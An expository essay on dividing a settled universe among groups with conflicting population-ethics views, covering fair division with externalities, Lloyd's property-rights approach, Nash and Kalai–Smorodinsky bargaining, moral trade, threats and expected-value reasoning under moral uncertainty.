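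For claimants with continuous measures that are never negative, Brânzei and colleagues prove that a swap-stable division always exists and needs at most (n − 1)n² cuts, which is 18 for three claimants. They divide the cake into n pieces that are equal by every measure of every claimant, so that no exchange changes anything. They also prove that every swap-stable division of the whole cake is proportional. But even for two claimants, no finite procedure that asks them to value pieces and mark cuts can always find a proportional division, although a quick procedure can guarantee each claimant 1/n² of her maximum.

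This difficulty would hardly matter if all galaxies were alike, but the assumption that no measure is negative matters a lot. An equal split of identical galaxies is swap stable, because each side would still run half of them in the same way after an exchange. But when c is 3, this split gives the critical-level side a score of −20 times its maximum. So a division can still be swap stable when spillovers are harmful, but swap stability no longer ensures proportionality.

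A proof in *Tight Asymptotic Bounds for Fair Division With Externalities* (Connor, Narayan and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why. It covers indivisible items with positive or negative spillovers. Whether one claimant envies another depends only on how much more she values having each item herself than the other having it. If a galaxy is worth 1 to the critical-level side in its own hands and −40 in the total side's hands, the difference is 41. The difference would also be 41 if the critical-level side valued the galaxy at 41 in its own hands and at 0 in the total side's. An equal split would give the critical-level side half its maximum in the second case, but something far worse than nothing in the first. A test for envy can't distinguish these cases, since it depends only on whether a claimant would like to trade places.

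In the usual theory of indivisible items, there is always a division in which removing a single item would eliminate any one claimant's envy of another. Connor and colleagues show that this can fail when there are spillovers, even if every value is 0 or 1 and nobody would rather see an item go to someone else. With n claimants, removing a number of items proportional to √n is always enough, and some cases require a number that grows this fast. If 10,000 claimants divided 20 billion galaxies, √n would be 100 and an equal share would be two million galaxies, so the flaw would be minor. Indivisibility is therefore a much smaller obstacle than disagreement about what counts as a good use of a galaxy.

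Moving the zero point could formally restore proportionality. If the critical-level side takes as its zero the outcome in which the total side controls everything, equal halves give it exactly half of the possible improvement. But its fair share would then be a universe it considers much worse than an empty one. *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items With Externalities* (2018) criticises Brânzei and colleagues' definition on different grounds. Their benchmark is a fraction of the value of the best possible division, so it is insensitive to many of the spillovers a claimant might face. The paper proposes another benchmark, called average-share. Averaging would set a very low benchmark here, however. If a side's benchmark were the average of its scores when each side in turn controlled everything, the critical-level side's benchmark would be about −20 times its maximum, and equal halves would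 meet it exactly.

The settlers could instead give a larger share to the side that suffers from spillovers, as compensation. But a side with a critical level of 3 would then get nearly all of the galaxies because it disliked the other side's plan so much, and a side with a critical level of 1 would have a reason to pretend its level was 3. Connor and colleagues describe a method that makes bundles everyone considers nearly interchangeable and hands them out at random, so nobody can expect to gain by misreporting their values. This works only because parties get no compensation for disliking their neighbours' plans.

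### Who has a claim

If every side with its own ranking of populations has an equal claim, the result depends on how finely we distinguish rankings. Suppose supporters of the total view and supporters of a critical level of 3 each get half of the galaxies. Some supporters of the total view then adopt a critical level of 0.01 and claim a share for their new view. Each of the three views now gets a third, but two of them are almost the same, so the total view's family has gone from 1/2 to 2/3. If the family had nine views, it would get 9/10. Every critical level gives a different ranking, so a family could produce any number of variants.

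Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, mentions a similar mistake among investors. If a provider offers four bond funds and one stock fund, many people put four-fifths of their savings into bonds, but if it offers one bond fund and four stock funds, similar people put only a fifth into bonds. They divide their money by the number of funds of each type, which has no bearing on how much of each they should own.

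The settlers could treat a family of nearly identical views as one view, but they would have to decide where each family ends. In the logarithmic model, supporters of two views whose critical levels differ by 0.1 are almost completely satisfied with each other's plans. A chain of 30 such steps leads from the total view to a view with a critical level of 3, whose supporters prefer an empty universe to the total view's plan. Any boundary along the chain would separate views that hardly differ, but without a boundary, strongly opposed views would belong to the same family.

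A better solution is to give the claims to people. If each of the roughly eight billion people alive today had an equal claim, 20 billion galaxies would come to about two and a half each. People who held the total view would have the same combined share however many versions of it they distinguished. But nearly everyone who would live in the galaxies would have no claim. Today's owners could promise to let the future inhabitants run their own affairs, but somebody else would already have decided how many inhabitants there should be.

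If future people have claims too, the side that creates more people gains more claimants. Suppose the total side and the side with a critical level of 3 start with equal halves, and everyone born in a share adopts its founders' view. The total side's half soon has about 20 times as many people as the other half. If they then redivided all the resources equally per person, the total side would get about 95 per cent, rising to about 99.8 per cent after another round of growth and redivision. The critical-level side could keep up only by creating people who it believes make the universe worse by existing. Supporters of the average view, who would rather create nobody, would lose almost everything in the first round.

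The settlers could prevent this by fixing the list of claimants in advance, but the possible lists resemble the views in dispute. Counting only people who will exist whatever the settlers choose is much like taking a person-affecting view. Counting everyone who will ever live gives more weight to larger populations, as the total view does. The settlers also couldn't draw up that list without first choosing a plan. They could give each share one vote, cast according to the average opinion of its inhabitants, but then population size wouldn't matter, much as on the average view. Adding people who could have existed but never will would require a way to weigh the claims of the indefinitely many people each plan leaves out.

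Despite these resemblances, a person can consistently choose one ranking and a list that resembles a different one. A supporter of the total view could agree to divide the galaxies among living people because only they can negotiate or start a war. But that reason concerns peace or practicality, not fairness. To decide which list is fair to everyone with a stake in the outcome, he would have to say whether people who might never exist have a stake, which is close to the question about populations that the division was supposed to avoid.

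### Giving each theory its own property

Lloyd's approach starts from a single person's uncertainty, so it needs no list of claimants. His example is a banker, J, who plans to give away most of her earnings. She has 60 per cent credence in a moral theory that favours global health charities and 40 per cent in one that favours helping future generations by fighting climate change. Lloyd finds it plausible that she should split her donations 60 to 40, but she wouldn't do so under several well-known rules for acting under moral uncertainty. She would give everything to global health if she followed the theory she finds most likely. She would do the same if she maximised expected value and, under each theory, a dollar to its preferred cause was five times as valuable as a dollar to the other.

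On Lloyd's approach, J imagines each theory as an economic agent that owns a share of her resources in proportion to her credence in it. Each agent is certain that its own theory is true, and can spend its share or make contracts with the other agents. J should do whatever the agents would do together. In her case they have nothing to offer each other, so she splits her donations 60 to 40.

Under this approach, splitting a theory into several versions doesn't change its total share. If J divides her 60 per cent credence in the first theory between two versions of it, they get 30 per cent each. By contrast, following the most likely theory puts a theory at a disadvantage if it has many versions. In another of Lloyd's examples, an action is the best available according to 98 theories with a credence of 1 per cent each, and the worst according to one theory with a credence of 2 per cent. Someone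 who followed the most likely theory would reject the action.

Extending the approach from one person to many brings back the question of who counts, because somebody has to decide whose credences determine the shares. Spillovers also remain a problem. If a settler has 60 per cent credence in the total view and 40 per cent in a critical level of 3, and divides the galaxies accordingly, the outcome scores about −24 times the maximum on the critical-level view. Lloyd does let his agents care about how the others use their property, so they could try to agree on something better. Splitting is attractive mainly where such agreements are unnecessary. Kaczmarek and colleagues, who defend a similar approach, say the intuition for splitting is stronger if the two causes neither help nor hinder each other, as with soup kitchens and deworming pills.

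One objection is that splitting is the wrong response to uncertainty about facts. A gambler who thinks a coin is 60 per cent likely to land heads does better on average by putting all of an even-money bet on heads than by splitting it 60 to 40. Lloyd replies that moral uncertainty is different. Maximising expected value almost certainly comes out ahead over many independent bets, but moral uncertainty doesn't average out in this way, because a theory that is right about one choice is right about every choice of the same kind. This is a fair reply to the claim that both kinds of uncertainty must follow the same rule, but it doesn't show that splitting is the right rule for morality. The case for splitting still rests largely on the intuition about cases like J's.

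A second objection is that the approach ignores how much is at stake. Suppose two theories are identical except that everything matters a hundred times as much on one of them. Moving credence from the weaker version to the stronger one does not change their combined share. Lloyd's preferred reply is that theories have no common unit of value. In one of his examples, from population ethics, the population rises from 6 billion to 24 billion while average happiness halves. If a unit of total happiness on the total view mattered as much as a unit of average happiness on the average view, the change would be 12 billion times as important on the total view. A different exchange rate between the two units would produce absurd results in other cases.

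If Lloyd is right about this, nobody can say that a critical-level supporter loses more from an equal division than a supporter of the total view gains. But the critical-level supporter can still object without a common unit for comparing her loss with others' gains, because she ranks the divided universe below an empty one.

The approach also has trouble with choices that people can't divide, such as whether to push one person in front of a trolley to save two. Lloyd would hold a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding equals the credence in it. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider this for someone with 10 per cent credence in a theory that favours pushing. One of them finds the lottery plausible, while another finds it "wildly unattractive". They also describe a version in which the person skips the lottery and takes the option most likely to win it. Galaxies are easier, because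 the settlers could hold a separate lottery for each one. With 20 billion galaxies, the difference between each theory's share and its credence would be negligible. But people would first have to decide, once for everyone, whether to settle any galaxies at all.

Lloyd thinks people should act as if they had always had their present credences, since their past opinions shouldn't determine what they do now. A donor who changes her mind can follow this rule by redirecting her next donation, but the rule is harder to apply to settled galaxies. If a settler stops believing in the total view after filling 12 billion galaxies, she can't return them to their original state, and few moral theories would allow her to remove the inhabitants.

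### How division affects the value of the future

The universe may be divided even if no division is fair. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) considers a future in which groups with different values control different parts of space, roughly in proportion to their power when settlement begins. The essay uses this possibility to criticise Nick Bostrom's Maxipok rule, which is that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

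Maxipok makes sense if nearly every possible future is either excellent or close to worthless, because then the main way to improve the future is to make an excellent one more likely. Dividing the universe undermines this assumption. Suppose one use of resources is vastly better than the others. The future may have nearly all of the possible value or nearly none if a single group controls everything, but with several groups it could have any fraction, depending on how much space belongs to those that choose the best use. People may also split their own resources between selfish and moral purposes, which creates more intermediate cases.

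The essay separates two ways in which an action can change expected value. Let P be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, with catastrophe counted as zero. If an action changes these to P′ and K′, it changes expected value by

(P′ − P)K + P′(K′ − K).

For example, suppose a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero but make the future 5 per cent less valuable. The first term is 0.01K and the second is −0.05K, so the government would do more harm than good, although it would be the right choice under Maxipok.

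The formula shows why shares could matter as much as survival. Suppose that humanity has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and that a group with the best values will then control 20 per cent of all resources while the others produce nothing of value. On a scale where the best possible future is worth 1, K is 0.2. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.002, but raising the group's share by one point adds 0.009.

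This calculation assumes that one group has the best values. If several incompatible rankings are equally defensible, each group can make the same calculation for itself, and any share one group gains comes from another. They could all spend heavily on influence before settlement begins and end up with the shares they would have had anyway. The essay suggests delaying the allocation of resources in space, possibly through a temporary ban on settlement. A delay would give people more time to reflect, but also more time to compete for power.

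The essay also warns that one group may produce things that another considers bad. This risk is especially serious on views that limit how good the universe can be but not how bad, though critical-level views can rank a divided future below an empty one even without such a limit. If a settler with a critical level of 3 expects an equal division with the total view's supporters, K is about −20 times what her side could achieve alone, so making settlement more likely to succeed lowers expected value on her ranking. She has reason to prevent settlement unless her side can expect more than 97.6 per cent of the resources or the other side agrees to use its share differently.

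## Bargaining, trade and weighted choice

An agreement about how each side uses its galaxies might leave everyone better off than a division in which neither side considers the other's wishes. In bargaining theory, economists describe a bargaining problem by the outcomes the parties could agree on, each party's score for those outcomes, and the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. Nobody has a reason to accept less than that, but many agreements may give everyone more, so the parties need some way to choose among them.

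### Two rules for a fair bargain

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the agreement with the largest product of gains. If two parties score u₁ and u₂ under an agreement, and d₁ and d₂ at the disagreement point, the Nash solution maximises

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived a different rule from a different set of axioms. Let b₁ and b₂ be the highest score each party could get without pushing the other below its disagreement point. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both parties the same fraction of their best attainable gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible:

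(u₁ − d₁)/(b₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(b₂ − d₂).

Neither rule needs a common unit for the parties' scores. Doubling every score of one party would double every product and leave every fraction unchanged, so each rule would select the same agreement. According to Rachmilevitch's *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions*, this is one of three axioms that both solutions satisfy. The others are that no available agreement is better for everybody than the selected one, and that parties in identical positions get identical scores.

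The two solutions differ in their fourth axiom. Nash's, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that if the parties would choose an agreement from a long list, they also choose it from any shorter list that still contains it. Kalai and Smorodinsky replace this with monotonicity. It requires that the second party not end up worse off when new options are added, provided that the first party's best attainable score stays the same and that, for each score the first party might get, the second could now get at least as much as before.

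For example, suppose Ann's party and Ben's party both score 0 without an agreement. One plan gives them 100 and 0, another gives them 0 and 100, and a third gives them 75 each. They can also divide their galaxies among the plans. Both rules select the third plan. Then somebody discovers a plan that gives Ann's party 100 and Ben's party 70. Nash's rule selects it, because 100 × 70 is more than 75 × 75, so Ben's party loses 5 points although its opportunities have only improved. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the parties divide their galaxies between the new plan and the one Ben's party likes best, and each gets about 77.

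But letting unused options affect the result is also somewhat odd. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, mention the possible justification that a party's best attainable score may affect what it can reasonably aspire to. They don't think independence of irrelevant alternatives is obviously required.

### The settlers' bargain

We can apply both rules to the logarithmic model, in which settlers divide a fixed stock of resources equally among however many people they create. Suppose one side holds the total view, the other holds a critical-level view with c = 1, and the universe stays empty if they fail to agree. As before, each side's score is a percentage of what it could get if it controlled everything, and an empty universe scores 0.

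Suppose first that the two sides can agree only on how to split the territory, and each then carries out its favourite plan. If the total side gets a share t, it scores 0.74 + 0.26t and the critical-level side scores 1 − t. The total side scores 0.74 even with no territory, because it values the good lives in the other side's galaxies.

| Method | What the sides agree on | Result | Total view | Critical level of 1 |
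|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | Territory | Total side gets 50% | 87% | 50% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Territory | Total side gets 21% | 79% | 79% |
| Nash | Territory | Total side gets 0% | 74% | 100% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | One welfare level for everyone | Welfare of 1.58 | 88% | 88% |
| Nash | One welfare level for everyone | Welfare of 1.71 | 84% | 95% |

Under Nash's rule, the total side gets no territory. Each percentage point of territory it received would add only about a quarter of a point to its score and take a full point from the other side's, which would lower the product. If neither side cared about the other's galaxies, both rules would give each side half.

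All three ways of splitting the territory have some claim to be fair, but they give the total side half, about a fifth and none of it respectively. A supporter of the total view could complain that Nash's rule penalises her side for being easy to please. A critical-level supporter could reply that equal division gives his side 50 per cent of what it wants and hers 87 per cent. Calling for a "fair" split does not settle this dispute, because each supporter has an exact and defensible standard of fairness.

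The sides can do better by agreeing on a single welfare level, and therefore a single population size, for all the galaxies. The total side's favourite level is 1 and the critical-level side's is 2. At a common level w, the total side scores we^(1−w) and the critical-level side scores (w − 1)e^(2−w). Nash's rule maximises the product of the scores, which gives a w of 1 + √½, or about 1.71. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule makes the scores equal, which gives a w of e/(e − 1), or about 1.58. With a million units of resources, the populations are about 181,000 and 206,000 respectively, both between the two sides' favourite populations.

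A population of this kind is a hybrid use, a single use of resources that scores well on two or more rankings at once. At a welfare level of 1.58, each side gets 88 per cent, 9 points more than under the Kalai–Smorodinsky split of territory. Hybrid uses work well here because each view's score falls slowly near its peak, so a small move towards the other side's favourite plan lowers one side's score slightly and raises the other's a lot. In this model, for any division in which people in different galaxies have different welfare levels, some common level is better for both sides. However, the critical-level side would prefer Nash's split of territory, which gives it everything, to either common level in the table, so not every hybrid is better for both sides than every division.

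The axiom that separates the two rules matters here too. Suppose everyone first agreed to rule out welfare levels below 1.5. Nash's rule would still select 1.71. But the total side's best attainable score would fall from 100 to 91 per cent, which would raise the Kalai–Smorodinsky level from 1.58 to 1.68. The total side would lose about 3 points as a result, even though neither rule had selected a level below 1.5.

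Nash's rule can also give the sides unequal weights, though someone has to choose them. Raising the total side's gain to the power p and the other side's to the power 1 − p gives an agreed level of 1 + √(1 − p). If the total side has three-quarters of the weight, the level is 1.5. Splitting a party into identical copies doesn't change the result if the copies divide its weight among them, since xᵃxᵇ = xᵃ⁺ᵇ.

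### What happens without agreement

An empty universe is a convenient disagreement point, but settlers who fail to agree might each take half the galaxies and use them as they like. The table shows how this alternative disagreement point changes the Nash solution when they bargain over a common welfare level.

| Critical level | If bargaining fails | Agreed welfare level | Total view | Critical-level view |
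|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody settles | 1.71 | 84% | 95% |
| 1 | Each side takes half | 1.42 | 93% | 75% |
| 3 | Nobody settles | 3.58 | 27% | 88% |
| 3 | Each side takes half | 1.85 | 79% | −987% |

When c is 1, the change benefits the total side, because it already gets 87 per cent without an agreement and has less to gain from one. The Kalai–Smorodinsky level also falls to about 1.42. When c is 3, the critical-level side accepts an outcome about ten times as bad as its ideal is good, because failing to agree would be twice as bad again. It can't hold out for a universe no worse than an empty one, because the total side would get at most 41 per cent from such an agreement and can get 60 per cent without one.

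A rule that divides gains fairly can still produce a terrible result for one party if the disagreement point is terrible for them. To call the final agreement fair, we need a reason to think the disagreement point is fair too, and that depends on who is entitled to what. The parties may also struggle to agree on a disagreement point before they start bargaining, since each can work out which one favours it.

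The result of Nash bargaining also depends on when it happens. In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if people bargained this way now, many might get most of what they want from a modest amount of ordinary goods. Once people were very rich, their remaining wants might be linear in resources, which would make them much harder to satisfy. The distribution of power and the likely result of disagreement could also have changed by then.

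### Moral trade

Bargains between people with different values already happen on a small scale. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines the term as trade that is possible because the parties have different moral views. In one of his examples, Victoria is a vegetarian for the sake of animals, and Paul gives 10 per cent of his income to fight global poverty. Paul agrees to stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to his cause. Each makes a small sacrifice for something they consider much more important.

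People can trade even over an issue on which they are directly opposed. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity that defends gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one that supports gun control. Since the donations would roughly cancel out, both prefer to send the $2,000 to Oxfam. If each instead thinks their own side's campaign is twice as effective as the other's, each sees the two donations as equivalent to $500 for their own side. They should still trade if each values a dollar to Oxfam more than a quarter of a dollar to their own campaign. A settler who wants more people and one who wants fewer could similarly agree to spend their resources on improving lives that will exist either way.

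Sometimes no single option is better for both parties than the default. Ord imagines two people who could achieve much more by working on the same project, but who would each rather work alone than join the other's project. They could toss a coin to choose the project, or the person whose project they choose could redirect some charitable donations to the other's favourite cause. Settlers with billions of galaxies would rarely need to toss a coin, because they could follow one side's plan in some galaxies and the other side's plan in others.

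Ord identifies trust as the main practical obstacle. Victoria has to trust both that Paul has given up meat and that he wouldn't have done so anyway. Receipts, repeated dealings and deposits can help with the first problem. The second is harder, because Paul himself may not know what he would have done. Someone might even start eating meat in the hope of being paid to stop.

Both problems would be worse in space. Settlers in the most distant reachable galaxies could never report back, and a party could falsely claim that it had planned to fill a galaxy with lives others consider bad. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that superintelligent AI could make unbreakable contracts and find trades that people would miss. Such contracts might ensure that people keep their promises, but they wouldn't by themselves show what people would have done without them.

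Even an honest trade is guaranteed to improve things only by the standards of the people who make it. Ord accepts that it could make things worse by the standards of others, though he thinks this is unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views take part. He also sees no clear way to add up the gains when the parties measure value differently. In the settlers' case, the people who would live in the galaxies couldn't take part in the trade that decided whether they would exist.

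### When trade achieves a lot

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect very large gains from trade between people with satiable values and people with linear ones, since the two groups barely compete for resources. Trade may also be possible between people who differ over which kinds of star system they want, how soon they want resources, or how willing they are to take risks. A minority that cares deeply about the welfare of digital minds could persuade an indifferent majority to protect those minds, provided this took few resources.

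They are much less hopeful about trade between two linear views that don't discount distant places and times. In principle, people who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom might agree to create beings who are both very blissful and very wise. But if only a narrow range of uses of resources comes close to the best on each view, a compromise is likely to fall far short on both. Each side then does about as well by keeping its own resources as by trading.

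Views that look similar can be especially hard to reconcile. In another example, Annie and Bob both value worship but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie may have more to gain from a deal with Claudia than from one with Bob, because no act of worship would satisfy both Annie and Bob.

The logarithmic model is only an apparent exception. Its two linear views get 84 and 95 per cent from a compromise because its settlers disagree only about the critical level and can choose an outcome between their ideals, which people with different narrow targets cannot do. Even within the model, whether an agreement satisfies both sides depends on c. When c is 3 and the alternative is an empty universe, the Nash solution gives the total side only 27 per cent.

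If narrow linear views can gain little from each other, their starting shares of resources matter a great deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that few people now have linear values on a cosmic scale, and that those who do are often altruists. If other people's values stop being satiable, altruists will have much more competition for distant galaxies.

### Threats

A threat is a commitment to do something the other party considers bad unless that party makes concessions. Ordinary trade leaves each party at least as well off, by its own standards, as if the other had never existed, but a party facing a threat may be worse off whether it gives in or refuses. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't studied the problem in depth and that little public research exists, partly because discussing threats could make them more likely.

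MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that carrying out even a few threats could cancel much of the benefit of trade, especially on views that count bad things more heavily than good ones. Threats that nobody carries out could also do damage. If people with the best values were less willing to make threats, they could lose most of their resources to others more willing. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't think it is obvious that all sides would accept a legal system that reliably prevented this, or that such a system would last.

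If no one makes destructive threats, they expect only supporters of linear views to end up far short of what they want after bargaining. With such threats, the future is likely to go very well on far fewer views, mainly those that subtract bad things from good ones before applying an upper limit and don't weigh the bad much more heavily than the good.

Threats can work even if everyone follows a fair bargaining rule. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both measure gains from the disagreement point, which is the outcome if no agreement is reached, so a party can benefit by making that outcome worse for the other. To prevent this, the settlers could measure gains from a neutral starting point, such as an empty universe. But a party that does better under the real disagreement point has little reason to accept a neutral one unless something outside the bargain compels it.

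### Weighting rankings by credence

So far, each party has been certain of its own ranking. A single settler might be unsure which ranking is correct. She could then choose the option with the highest expected moral value, which she calculates by multiplying the option's value on each ranking by her credence in that ranking and adding the results. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology*, study this method and note that a group whose members disagree could use it too.

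Combining several critical-level views is simple. If she has credence p in a critical level of c₁ and 1 − p in a critical level of c₂, the expected value of a population with n people and total welfare S is

p(S − c₁n) + (1 − p)(S − c₂n) = S − [pc₁ + (1 − p)c₂]n.

She therefore acts as if she were certain of a critical level equal to the average of the two, weighted by her credences. Few is better than Many if the critical level is above about 1.01. If she divides her credence between only the total view and a critical level of 5, she should choose Few once her credence in the critical level of 5 exceeds about 20 per cent.

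Rankings other than the total view tend to lose influence as numbers grow. Suppose a settler divides her credence between the total and average views and considers adding one person whose life is good but below average. On the total view, the addition is worth the same however many people already exist. On the average view, it does harm, but the harm shrinks towards zero as the existing population grows. As long as the settler has some credence in the total view, however small, adding the person has positive expected value once the population is large enough. The reverse is true on number-dampened views.

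Greaves and Ord find the same pattern when a choice affects the risk of extinction or the settlement of space. In one example, people give up 10 per cent of their quality of life for a century so that humanity can settle 100,000 planets. Each settlement lasts 200,000 years on average, with a tenth of Earth's population and lives half as good. On the total view, the benefit is 100 million times the loss to existing people. Someone who otherwise held the person-affecting view, that only existing people matter, should support settlement if her credence in the total view were more than about one hundred-millionth of her credence in the person-affecting view.

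This does not always favour larger populations. If the new lives are mediocre, or if a settler gives enough credence to high critical levels, the critical-level views can dominate the calculation and count against settlement. Greaves and Ord also leave out rankings that are circular or have gaps, and say they have very little idea how to include all such views in a plausible theory.

These results could be a reason to reject the method. It implies a version of the Repugnant Conclusion in which, for any population of excellent lives, some vast population of lives only just above the averaged critical level is better. This holds even for someone who thinks all critical-level views, including the total view, are almost certainly false. Greaves and Ord compare this implication to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomically large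 reward. If you maximise expected value, you may have to hand over the wallet, however unlikely you think he is to be telling the truth.

Greaves and Ord think the realistic cases are more like buying home insurance, because a reasonable person should probably have at least 1 per cent credence in the total or critical-level views. This is a good reason not to dismiss the method over extreme cases alone. But someone with 99 per cent credence in a person-affecting view could still find it odd to let the remaining 1 per cent determine what happens to every galaxy, and Greaves and Ord don't consider that reaction unreasonable.

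### Whether theories share a unit of value

Expected value also requires a common scale. Suppose population A has four people at welfare level 50, and B has sixteen people at 25. B is better by 200 units on the total view and worse by 25 on the average view, so someone with equal credence in both views seems to have reason to choose B. But we could multiply every value on the average view by a million without changing its ranking or the ratios between its differences. B would then be worse by 25 million units on the average view, and A would have the higher expected value. If a moral theory consists only of a ranking and those ratios, as some philosophers believe, it does not determine which scale is right.

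Greaves and Ord describe several replies, one of which is to look for cases where two theories seem to agree about value. For example, the total view and a person-affecting view might assign the same value to making an existing person happier and differ only on whether future people also count. The calculation about settling 100,000 planets relies on this kind of agreement.

It is less clear at what population size to match the total and average views. We could match them at a million people, by giving a one-unit rise in everyone's welfare the same value on both views. A unit of average welfare is then worth a million units of total welfare, and equal credence in the two views favours Many. If we match them at eight billion people, equal credence favours Few. The result changes at about one billion, and neither theory specifies which size to use.

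Structural methods instead give each theory a similar spread of values across the options. Range normalisation makes the difference in value between the best and worst options the same for every theory. Variance normalisation, which Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord have defended, gives every theory the same variance, a measure of how far its values typically lie from their average. These methods prevent a theory from gaining influence merely because its numbers are large, which makes it harder for the total view to dominate.

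Which option the settlers should choose can depend on the method. For a settler torn between the total view and a critical level of 5, comparing the views in raw welfare units favours Few once her credence in the critical level exceeds about 20 per cent. With variance normalisation over Few, Many and Empty, the threshold is about 34 per cent. Removing Empty raises it to 50 per cent, even though nobody would have chosen Empty, since both views rank it below Few. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest avoiding such effects by measuring the spread only over options that no other option beats on every theory. The spread could also be measured over all conceivable options, but it is hard to say what those are or how to weight them.

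Others hold that moral theories already have values on a universal scale. The average view would then have many versions with the same ranking but different stakes, and a person would have some credence in each. A subjectivist about these comparisons would let each person adopt any of a wide range of scales. Both replies make the calculation possible, but they would replace some of the disagreement about the ranking with disagreement about the scale, so two settlers with the same credences in the total and average views could still reach opposite conclusions about the galaxy.

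### A parliament of theories

Bargaining can avoid the need for a common scale. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others have proposed that a person who is uncertain about morality should imagine a parliament whose delegates represent different moral theories. If the delegates only voted, a theory with 51 per cent of the seats could win every time, so the outcome depends heavily on the deals they make. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) makes this idea precise by replacing voting with Nash's rule, with each theory's gain raised to the power of the person's credence in it. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explores a similar approach that gives each theory resources in proportion to the person's credence in it, as in Lloyd's proposal about property rights.

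Nash's rule favours compromises that several theories rate highly. Suppose one option scores 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, another scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.7 on both. If 0 is the disagreement point for each theory, the rule selects the third option for any credence in the first theory between 30 and 70 per cent.

But the result of bargaining can depend on how many decisions the person considers together. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend a budget on reducing the risk of extinction or on helping homeless people. She is torn between a utilitarian theory, on which the budget matters much more, and common-sense morality, on which the decision about killing matters much more. If she treats the decisions separately, she tosses a coin for each, which scores 0 on average on both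 theories. If she treats them as one, she refuses to kill and spends the money on extinction risk, which scores 9 out of a possible 10 on both.

Settlers should certainly avoid negotiating one galaxy at a time. But nobody can follow the obvious advice to consider every decision at once, and any smaller grouping seems arbitrary. Maximizing expected value avoids this difficulty when the theories agree that the issues are independent.

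Nash's rule also treats some very different outcomes as equally good. If values are linear, dividing the galaxies equally gets the same score as tossing a coin for all of them, because the rule uses each theory's expected score. People who want to split their donations between two causes would not usually be just as happy to toss a coin for the whole sum, which suggests that the rule doesn't capture why they want to split.

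In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that at least one version of maximising expected value was better than bargaining. In the published version, they regard it as an open question whether bargaining is better or worse than expected value with structural normalisation.

The disagreement point is also less clear for theories than for settlers, since there is no fact about what theories would do if they failed to agree. Suppose a person is torn between the total view and a critical level of 5. If the disagreement point is an empty galaxy, Nash's rule gives the whole galaxy to Few unless her credence in the total view exceeds about 81 per cent. If the disagreement point is instead that each theory gets whichever of Few and Many it ranks lower, the rule divides the galaxy between the two plans in proportion to her credences. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider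 both kinds of disagreement point, along with a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding the outcome equals the credence in it, and find no uniquely compelling reason to prefer any of them.
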